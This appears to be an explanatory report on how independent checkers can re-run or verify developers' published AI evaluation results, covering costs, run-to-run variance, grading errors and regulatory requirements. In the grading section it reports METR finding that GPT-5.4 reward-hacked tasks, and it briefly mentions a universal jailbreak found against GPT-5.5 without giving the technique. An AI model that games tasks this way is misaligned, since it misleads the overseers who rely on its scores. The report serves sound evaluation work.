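# Which AI evaluations an outside checker can re-run, and how to verify the rest

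## What it takes to run someone else's AI test again

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how well its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop harmful use) work. The companies that develop models run these tests on their own models before release and publish the results, usually in a system card, a long document that describes the model. A developer may release a model because it tested below some danger threshold, and regulators and customers may accept the release for the same reason. An outside checker is a person or body independent of the developer who tries to confirm a reported result, most directly by running the test again. Anyone who can buy access to the model can re-run some evaluations, but even the developer could not re-run others.

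Suppose an outside checker has to confirm four results that a developer has published about a new model. The model answered 71% of a 500-question biology set correctly. It finished 38% of 60 software tasks, working alone in a code editor. In a trial with 80 volunteers, the half who had the model wrote better laboratory plans than the half who had only the internet. A dozen specialists spent two weeks attacking the model's safeguards and found one way through, which the developer has since closed.

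### Four kinds of evaluation

The 71% comes from a question set, a fixed list of questions that evaluators put to a model and grade automatically. Some sets are multiple choice. When questions have many acceptable answers, a second language model often grades the responses against a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide to tests of this kind, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026.

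The 38% comes from agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Asked to repair a bug, it might read the files, edit one, run the program's tests, see a failure and try again. The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools, memory and retries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a harness that preserves state and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. The 38% therefore measures the model and the harness together.

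The trial with volunteers is a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the strict version as a randomised controlled trial that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on some outcome. Researchers assign people to the two groups by chance, so that a difference in results can be attributed to the AI. The same paper notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for changes in performance from one model version to the next, with no human participants involved.

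Expert red-teaming is an open-ended search by skilled people for harmful or unintended behaviour in a model or its safeguards. It often produces a discovery rather than a score, unlike the other tests. For example, OpenAI's playbook describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for the model GPT-5.5, meaning a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards across many prompts.

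### Five ways to check a result

A rerun repeats the test on the same model, with the same materials and set-up. For the biology result, the checker gives the model the 500 questions again and compares the new score with 71%. In re-scoring, the checker regrades the saved outputs of the original run, such as the code the model wrote for the 60 software tasks, without running the model again. Re-analysis starts from the raw data. With the volunteers' marks and a list of who was in which group, a checker can recompute the difference between the groups and its margin of error.

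Replay means giving a model a recorded input again to see whether the recorded behaviour recurs, as when the checker resends the specialists' successful attack. Repetition means running a new test of the same design with new people or a new team. Of the five, only repetition would involve recruiting another 80 volunteers.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computer science society that awards badges to papers whose results have passed a check, defines three relevant terms in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' artifacts (their software, data and scripts). Replicability means that an independent group gets the same result with artifacts it developed entirely by itself. A developer who reruns the biology questions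 and gets the same score has shown repeatability, and an outsider who does the same with the developer's artifacts has shown reproducibility. An outsider who writes 500 new biology questions and gets the same score has shown replicability.

ACM's three terms are too coarse for a checker. ACM counts raw data and analysis scripts as artifacts, so by its definition an outsider has reproduced a result whether they reran the whole test or only recomputed a percentage from the developer's spreadsheet. Repeating the volunteer trial wouldn't fit any of the three terms neatly, because it would use the developer's protocol but collect all new data.

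The terms for re-running a test also vary in meaning. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains that the society swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020 but left earlier badges unchanged, so two papers with the same badge may have passed different checks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "replication testing" for re-executing an evaluation to confirm its results, in the fullest version with identical prompts and scoring methods, which ACM now calls reproduction. When a report describes a result as replicated or reproduced, readers need to know what the checker ran, on which model and with whose materials.

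Outside assessors often test a model with their own methods, which is easy to mistake for checking the developer's result. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate function because it shows whether a safety conclusion holds under a different approach. It provides little evidence about whether the developer's figure is accurate. If an assessor's own biology questions produce a score of 60%, the developer's reported 71% may still be accurate.

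### The five things a rerun needs

Replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as "often difficult to achieve". One product name can cover several versions with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards. Tests for dangerous abilities often need a version with few safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the ability, and that version is not normally sold to the public. Even the released version can vary with the company that serves it. The International Network warns that providers may run the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because they store its numbers at lower precision or let it read less text at once. Results still vary somewhat when the checker sets the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero,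 because providers process requests in batches.

A checker also needs the tasks and their answers. Many question sets are public, but if the questions or answers were in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, a high score may reflect memory. Evaluators respond by keeping tasks private. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models, keeps some sets of test tasks that it shares with no external body, and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. Keeping tasks private makes the results more believable but prevents anyone else from rerunning the test. A checker who obtains the tasks also needs the right version, since evaluators correct faulty questions and drop unsolvable ones over time.

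The checker also needs the test's set-up, including its budget. For a question set, this can be just the prompt template, the temperature, the amount of reasoning the model may do and the number of attempts per question. For agentic tasks, it includes the entire harness and a limit on how much the model may spend. OpenAI's playbook cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated computer networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. A checker limited to the smaller budget might therefore report a much lower score even if neither side made a mistake.

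A rerun also needs a grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, to decide whether each output counts as a success. An answer key for multiple-choice questions is easy to share. A language model used as a judge has its own version and settings, and it may grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. Human graders make judgement calls that can change a result substantially. When METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, evaluated GPT-5.4, it first estimated the model's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, meaning the model could complete, at a set success rate, tasks that take a person about that long. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, as OpenAI recounts. A checker who used the same tasks and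 harness but counted reward hacking as success would have got the larger figure.

Some tests need comparable people as well. The result of an uplift trial depends partly on its volunteers, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several ways they can differ between trials, including their expertise, their practice with AI, and whether the group without the model secretly uses another one. Red-teaming depends at least as much on who does it. A new team brings different skills and ideas, and if its members have read about the first team's attack, they don't start from the same point.

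The table sets out what a checker can usually get for each kind of evaluation without the developer's help.

| | Question set | Agentic tasks | Human uplift trial | Expert red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Often, while that version is on sale | Often, while that version is on sale | Doubtful: the model may have changed since the trial | Partly: the developer may have patched the safeguards |
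| Tasks and answers | Yes if public, no if private | Yes if public, along with the files and software each task runs in | Only if the developer publishes them | No fixed list exists |
| Set-up and budget | Yes, if the developer states a few settings | Only if the developer releases the harness and states the budget | Only if the developer publishes the protocol | In outline: testers improvise |
| Grader | Yes: an answer key or a grading model | Yes for automatic tests, harder for human review | New expert markers | New expert judges |
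| Comparable people | Not needed | Not needed | New volunteers of a similar kind | Other experts, with other skills |

### What official texts require

The European Union has the most explicit reproducibility requirement. Appendix 3.1 of *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of a code for developers of general-purpose AI models, commits signatories to ensuring that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its glossary defines reproducibility as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results using the same input data", with the same computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers can validate, reproduce or improve on the results. This is close to ACM's current definition. The requirement applies to model evaluations in general, with no exception for uplift trials or red-teaming,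 whose conditions may be impossible to restore. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate tool for meeting the EU's AI Act.

The glossary gives developers several ways to show reproducibility, including successful reproduction by an independent third party, peer review, and secure release of enough data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the Commission body that receives developers' reports. A developer can therefore meet the standard without any outsider rerunning the test, and can share the materials for a rerun with the regulator alone.

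The code also requires signatories to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their report to the AI Office. Five samples show a reader what the model's answers look like but are too few to confirm a score. Five random answers would include exactly three correct ones about 30% of the time if the invented model's true success rate on the biology questions were 71%, and about 31% of the time if it were only 50%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and a checker in its position should do so.

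The code gives outside evaluators firmer support. Under Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, signatories commit to giving them adequate access, information, time and computing budget, and the budget expressly includes re-runs. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Signatories must bring in such evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than one already assessed, or unless they have searched and found nobody qualified. Under the appendix, these evaluators test the model but don't have to repeat the developer's own tests, so a signatory can comply in full without having its published figures checked.

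The International Network's guide is more practical and much narrower. It recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, including the logs of any model that acted as judge. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting, because without these the logs may not be interpretable or reproducible later. Evaluators are also advised to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps, which amounts to a small rerun. The guide covers only automated evaluations, not agentic tasks, red-teaming or uplift studies, though it notes that much of its advice also suits agentic tests. For uplift studies it refers readers to *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a collection of practices that may promote validity and reproducibility, published by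 the research institute RAND. Of the invented developer's four results, the guide fully covers only the biology score.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as signed in December 2025, required developers to keep records of their tests and results detailed enough for third parties to replicate them, according to the National Law Review. That duty may not have survived an amendment the governor signed on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole original article, and none of the new article's ten section titles mentions test records or replication. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written while the amendment was pending,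 describes a lighter duty on large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of any third-party involvement in them. The replication duty may still appear in the new article, perhaps under "Duties and obligations", but a checker would need to find it there before relying on the December 2025 wording.

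## Re-running automated question sets

The 71% score on the biology set is the cheapest of the fictional developer's four results to check, and its rerun can come closest to the original test. The checker gets the questions, sets the prompt and model settings, queries the model, grades the answers and compares the new score with the 71%.

### From the questions to a second score

A checker may not be able to tell from a benchmark's name which questions the developer used. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs public benchmarks on new models, lists two versions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* lists the original 2,500 questions, and *AI Model Evaluations* lists a revised set of 1,000, called HLE-Diamond. A checker who runs one version can't confirm a score on the other.

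A checker also needs the prompt and settings, which developers rarely publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from public reports and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings it considers the minimum for a rerun. For question sets, that minimum is the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the minimum settings on average, and developers gave none. Reporting standards such as STREAM call for more detail, but for now a checker usually has to request the settings from the developer. If the developer doesn't answer, the checker can try several plausible settings and report the score under each.

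The order of the answer options or the wording around a question can also change a score, so the checker needs the developer's full prompt template. The checker should use that template unchanged, even if it is clumsy, because a better prompt would make the rerun a different test. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should improve the template.

The International Network's guide recommends testing on a few questions before the full run, to catch bugs early. The checker should also ask for a dated version of the model where the developer offers one, because the developer can change a model without changing its name.

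Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because a program can extract the chosen letter and check it against the key. For open-ended answers, the checker needs the same grading model, model version and rubric as the original evaluation. The new score will almost never match the original exactly, so the checker has to decide whether the gap is bigger than chance would produce.

### What a rerun costs

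In 2022, researchers at Stanford University ran 30 models through HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that paid access cost $85 for the cheapest model and $10,926 for the most expensive, and that the whole run cost roughly $100,000.

The price of a given level of performance has since fallen a lot, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because developers' best models are larger and do more reasoning. Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and the user pays for every token. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 testing more than 80 others, or about $430 for each reasoning model and at most about $30 for each of the others.

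Standard suites cost still more in 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of running its whole Intelligence Index at about $500 for GPT-5.5 on low effort, $1,200 for the same model on medium effort and $4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7 on maximum effort. The last two runs got the same score. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) was reporting an average cost per task of $0.82 to $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the effort setting, and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. These averages overstate the cost of a question set because the index includes agentic benchmarks, where a single task can run to many steps. Three such benchmarks made up half of the index's weight when Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights in June.

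OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, gives a price for questions alone. It regularly runs GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon in first place, at an average of 9.5 cents a question, or about $19 for a full run. At that price, the invented developer's 500 biology questions would cost about $48, and the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a large general-knowledge set, about $1,140. The most expensive model listed cost 84 cents a question, so a checker should first look up the price of the particular model.

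The model's fees seldom prevent a checker from rerunning a single question set. They start to matter when the checker wants dozens of sets, several repeats of each, or a rerun for every new version of the model. A checker can save some of that money by finding an existing outside result, but Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

### Running only part of the set

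A small part of a question set often gives nearly the same ranking of models as the whole. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues (2023) cut the computing needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking. Many questions add little to a ranking because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong. Sets of agentic tasks can be cut much less before the ranking changes.

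A related method, tinyBenchmarks, predicts the full-set score itself from a model's answers to 100 well-chosen questions. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It estimates how difficult each question is, and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, from the answers of many earlier models. It then combines these estimates with the new model's answers to estimate the model's ability and predict its score. For MMLU, a general-knowledge set with about 14,000 questions, Hugging Face puts the error at about 2%.

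Neither result justifies confirming a developer's figure from a handful of questions, because a small set can preserve the ranking of models without preserving their scores. Suppose three models score 71%, 66% and 60% on a full set and 64%, 59% and 53% on a small part of it. The order is the same, but every score is seven points lower. The tinyBenchmarks method does estimate a score, but it assumes that the questions that were hard for earlier models are also hard for the new one. That assumption may fail for a model trained heavily on biology, and unusual models are the kind a checker might want to examine. The International Network treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

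A plain random sample is safer for this purpose because the checker can calculate its error without assuming anything about other models. The standard error, or typical chance deviation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of questions the model answers correctly and *n* is the number of questions sampled. For a model that scores 80% on a sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. With 100 questions, it is 4 points. About 95% of samples will give a score within two standard errors of the true value.

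| Questions in the sample | Standard error at a score of 80% | 95% margin | Cost at 9.5 cents a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points | $10 |
| 250 | 2.5 points | ±5.0 points | $24 |
| 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points | $48 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points | $95 |

These margins show a problem with fixed tolerances. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the upkeep of Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 tests. The maintainers expect a new implementation to match the reference result within 5%. Contributors often check this on a random subset, capped at $100 or at 10 to 20% of the data. If 5% means percentage points and the subset has 100 questions, a faithful rerun of a model that scores 80% would miss the target about one time in five. The paper says larger deviations are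 fairly common and attributes them to unpublished settings, but some will be due to chance in sampling.

The developer can shrink the error without adding questions by releasing its mark for each question. The checker can then compare the two runs question by question, which removes the effect of drawing an easy or hard sample. Abbas and colleagues give the formula for comparing two models this way, and it works equally well for two runs of one model. The checker takes the difference in marks on each question, finds the standard deviation of those differences and divides it by the square root of the number of questions. If 8% of the marks differ between the runs, equally in both directions, the standard error on 100 questions is 2.8 points instead of 4.

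### How far two honest runs can differ

When the checker reruns the whole set, both runs use the same questions, so only the answers and the grading can vary. If chance affects each question separately, the formula above then gives the maximum standard deviation from run to run, which is 1.3 points for a score of around 80% on 1,000 questions. The actual figure will usually be much lower, since a model gets most questions right every time or wrong every time. With 8% of the marks changing, two full runs of 1,000 questions would typically differ by about 0.9 points.

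OpenRouter's figures are mostly consistent with this. It lists a standard deviation for 15 of the models that scored 90% or more on GPQA Diamond, and for 13 of them it is 1 point or less. Two models further down the list have standard deviations above 13 points. If every run covered all 198 questions, chance variation in the answers could explain only about 3 points of that, so something else must have changed, perhaps how a particular provider served the model. OpenRouter runs the set partly to catch such faults. A checker who finds a gap this large should try another provider before doubting the developer.

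Batching makes answers vary even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The number of requests in a batch, which depends on how busy the service is, affects that order. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

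The company tested this by sending one prompt 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were the same. A checker who runs an open model on their own machines can use this fix, though the model will run more slowly. Someone who buys access to a closed model can't, and may not be able to set the temperature. Scale AI, a data company that helped create Humanity's Last Exam, sets it to zero on its leaderboard only "when configurable". Multiple-choice scores vary less than open-ended ones, because differently worded answers often end in the same letter.

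Repeating the test measures whatever variation is left. To decide how many repeats to use, Abbas and colleagues put 100 random questions to a model ten times each. They add repeats until the variation in marks on the same question, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the variation in average marks between questions.

Graders can add far more variation than rounding does. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, audited four benchmarks that test whether models can use software tools. They ran one, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same model and the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. An honest checker could therefore have got a score almost 19 points below the one a developer published.

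The grader's design explains part of this. On every run, a language model writes a new list of key points for each task and grades the work against it, so two runs can apply different criteria to the same task. The benchmark's default grading model was also weaker than the one recommended in its own paper. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of success on each run, the standard deviation of the scores would be 4.7 points. The real scores varied at least that much, so either the verdicts on individual tasks hardly repeated from run to run, or something shifted whole runs at once.

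The tested model's work also changed between the 23 runs, and Vaghasiya and colleagues warn that their figures mix the two sources of variation. Separating them would require re-scoring one saved set of outputs. Tool use also leaves more room for variation than exam questions do, so results from a question set with a fixed, written rubric should vary less. Still, a checker should find out whether the rubric is fixed before rerunning any model-graded test, and should grade a sample of the answers by hand.

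### What blocks a cheap rerun

Outsiders can't do many reruns that would cost under $100 because the questions are private. Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way for outsiders to use a private set without risking contamination, and they have trouble getting results on such sets for their repository. Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, have both public and private questions. Scale AI's published leaderboard for that benchmark gave scores for all the public questions and no results for the private ones. An outsider can rerun that leaderboard, but can't use the private questions to check whether a model had memorised the public ones.

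Hazardous questions are harder to share. If a set tests whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, its answer key contains correct advice on making one. The owner can't publish it and may not be willing to send it to a checker who lacks secure storage. WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards that Li and colleagues released in 2024, leaves out the most sensitive material and tests related knowledge instead. Anyone can run it on any model, but it can't confirm a developer's score on a private set. The checker's best option may be to ask the owner of the private set to rerun it and rely on the owner's account.

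The third obstacle is that a model may be withdrawn. On 16 June 2026, a week after Claude Fable 5 was released, Artificial Analysis ranked it first in its index but noted that it was unavailable. Until access returned, no outside checker could have reproduced the score. Developers also retire old models permanently. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, avoid this problem as long as someone has kept the right version.

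### The FrontierMath disagreement

Outside scores often differ from developers' scores, or from one another. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores were more than 5% apart. They used the same threshold for every benchmark, even small ones, so some of the gaps will be due to chance.

The best-known case involves FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch tested the o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%.

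Epoch suggested several explanations, which the news site TechCrunch reported that month. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power on each problem, or a different set of problems, since the November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 and Epoch's later version had 290. There was also reason to think the model had changed. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs another benchmark and had tested o3 in December, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score for o3, close to Epoch's 10%.

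Epoch's test therefore wasn't a strict rerun, and it didn't show that the 25% was false. It did show that the version of o3 sold to customers didn't solve a quarter of FrontierMath in an ordinary set-up, though the headline figure would have led them to expect that. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion by stating the model version, computing budget and set of problems next to the number.

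A checker in Epoch's position can test some of the possible explanations as well as list them. Scoring the released model on the older 180 problems alone would show how much the change of problems mattered, and raising the computing budget would test another explanation. Changing one thing at a time takes a few extra runs. The December model was the one part of the original test that Epoch couldn't get, so if a gap remained after the other experiments, the model would probably be the cause.

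### What a matching score leaves open

If the two scores match, the checker has good evidence that the developer ran the test it described and reported the result accurately, though the score itself can still be wrong.

FrontierMath is a later example. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists two versions of the problems and labels the first as old. Epoch released the second in June 2026, and its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Anyone who reran the first version with the right model, problems and settings could have closely matched a developer's score and confirmed a flawed number.

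A grading program that makes a mistake will repeat it on every run, so a checker who only compares scores won't notice it. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer-service task in which the model correctly calculated that a customer's remaining flights would cost $708. The grading program marked the answer wrong because it searched for the text "1628", a total that included flights the customer had asked to cancel. Across the four benchmarks, the official verdict differed from the human experts' verdict on 92 of 496 tasks.

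The developer may also have tuned its prompt on the same questions it used for the final score, which the International Network lists among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. Such tuning inflates both the original score and a rerun with the same prompt, as does contamination. A checker can test for both problems by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops, though this takes much more work than a rerun.

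Faulty questions are easier to find, provided the checker can see the questions and knows someone who understands the subject. If the answer key were wrong on 10% of the 500 biology questions, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of those questions more than 99% of the time.

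## Re-running long agentic tasks

Checking the hypothetical developer's claim that its model finished 38% of 60 software tasks takes much more work than checking the biology score. The checker has to rebuild the files and software each task runs in, install the same harness and let the model work through every task step by step. Scores on small sets of agentic tasks also vary a lot from run to run, so a single rerun often can't show whether the 38% is right.

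### What a rerun multiplies

An agentic rerun costs roughly the number of tasks, times the attempts per task, times the cost of one attempt, which includes every step the model takes and the grading at the end.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts at software repair. The average attempt used about 31 tool calls and 426,000 tokens. In the harnesses they used, the model rereads the whole record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, doubling the steps from 50 to 100 roughly quadruples the tokens the model reads, from about 1.3 million to about 5 million.

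Providers often charge less for text they have just processed, but a checker can accidentally lose that discount by sending requests through a gateway. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test of models' computer-security skills, cost half as much to run when requests went straight to the providers, and the scores didn't change.

Much of the public cost data comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. That is less than $2 an attempt, but each set-up tried each task only once. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts at each task per set-up, which it considers statistically credible, would cost about $320,000.

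Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 attempts, and the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The cost of a run depends heavily on the model. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 68% of a set of 50 coding tasks in the same harness, but the run cost $1,351 with Opus 4.1 and $506 with Sonnet 4.5.

Some tests cost far more per task. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face estimates that running OpenAI's o1 as the agent costs about $400 a paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with a small model adds $66 a paper, and renting graphics processors brings the total to about $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, twice the cost of the attempts.

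ExploitBench has 41 tasks and gives each model three attempts at each, so a full evaluation takes 123 attempts. For the cheapest model, the mean cost was $0.77 per attempt, or about $95 for the full evaluation. GPT-5.5 cost $51 per attempt and about $6,300 in total, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview cost $204 per attempt and about $25,000 in total. When the harness also sent Mythos Preview reminders during its attempts, the full evaluation cost about $37,000.

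The table shows what eight attempts at each task would cost for several of these tests. The figures for single HAL runs come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026).

| Test | One attempt at each task | Eight attempts at each task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coding tasks, median HAL run | $163 | $1,300 |
| 50 coding tasks, most expensive HAL run | $1,600 | $12,800 |
| GAIA, 165 tasks for a general assistant, most expensive HAL run | $2,829 | $22,600 |
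| ExploitBench, 41 tasks, GPT-5.5 | $2,100 | $16,900 |
| ExploitBench, 41 tasks, Mythos Preview | $8,400 | $66,900 |
| PaperBench, 20 papers, o1 | $9,500 | $76,000 |
| All nine HAL benchmarks, nine models | $40,000 | $320,000 |

Ndzomga gives a median cost of $3.26 a task for HAL's coding tasks and a maximum of $32. At those prices, running the invented developer's 60 tasks once would cost about $200 with a typical model and $1,900 with the most expensive one.

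### The $46,000 "reproduction"

Hugging Face also describes an "independent reproduction" of the HAL evaluation by Ndzomga, which came to almost the same cost, $46,000. Ndzomga got this figure by adding up the costs HAL had already logged for 242 runs, each of one agent on one benchmark, without re-running any of them. His total is higher because HAL had added runs after publishing its paper. He also co-authored that paper. When two figures match, a checker should find out whether anyone ran the test again.

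Ndzomga asked whether evaluators could skip some tasks. He kept only those that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which would make a run about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if all tasks cost the same. Hugging Face puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times, compared with 100 to 200 times for question sets. Even with a 3.5-fold saving, running the leaderboard with eight attempts at each task would cost about $91,000.

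The shorter sets ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones, but they were much worse at predicting scores. Ndzomga's best methods explained 90% of the variation in full scores when he held out one agent at a time, but only 65% when he held out every agent that used a particular harness. The second test is closer to a checker's position with a new product. He calls the approach inappropriate for absolute claims about what an agent can do.

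The 38% is an absolute claim, so the checker should run all 60 tasks. If the budget covers only 60 attempts, one attempt at every task is better than two attempts at half of them, because choosing half the tasks adds another source of error.

### How identical runs come apart

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much agentic scores vary when nothing in the test changes. They tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests, in two harnesses at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times.

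Within each set-up, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in the same harness at the same temperature, so a developer who ran it once could honestly have reported either figure.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread. Another model, Qwen3-32B, ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two of its runs diverged on a task to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run produced a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Every step in an agentic task depends on the steps before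 it, so a tiny difference near the start can change the outcome.

Scores vary more on a smaller set. If the invented developer's 60 tasks are about as unpredictable as these 500, the standard deviation of a single run is 1.5 × √(500/60), or about 4.3 points. The gap between two honest single runs has a standard deviation of about 6.1 points, and about 95% of gaps will be under 12 points. A checker who gets 28% therefore hasn't shown that the developer's 38% was wrong. If the developer and the checker each ran the set five times and compared averages, about 95% of gaps would be under about 5 points.

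Confirming small differences between agents is expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent on all 500 tasks, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. At HAL's median of $3.26 a task, those runs would cost about $15,000 and $59,000 per agent, respectively. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs per set-up on a single coding task, which gives a good measure of the variation on that task but can't confirm a score on a whole benchmark.

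Two runs with the same total score may also have solved quite different tasks, so a checker should compare results task by task. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduces a harness for software repairs, reports six GPT-4 runs on a smaller version of SWE-bench. Each run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but across all six the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

The same attempts can also produce different scores, depending on how the evaluator counts them. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Its score is 52.9% if a task counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, and 15.5% if all five must succeed. A checker has to find out which rule the developer used before comparing scores.

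Hugging Face cites a result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which a score of 60% on one run can fall to 25% when all eight runs must succeed. If the agent had the same 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 1.7% of them (0.6⁸). The reported 25% is much higher, so the agent probably solves some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. After a few runs, a checker could concentrate repeat attempts on the tasks with mixed results.

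The models in Bjarnason's study weren't the strongest available, and stronger ones might be more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times, on GAIA and on 26 tasks from τ-bench. For each task they calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the results over the tasks. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, one it solves four times out of five scores 0.36, and one it solves three times out of five scores 0.04.

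Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the smaller ones often matched or beat the larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency with other measures, such as how well an agent copes with rephrased instructions, and found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA.

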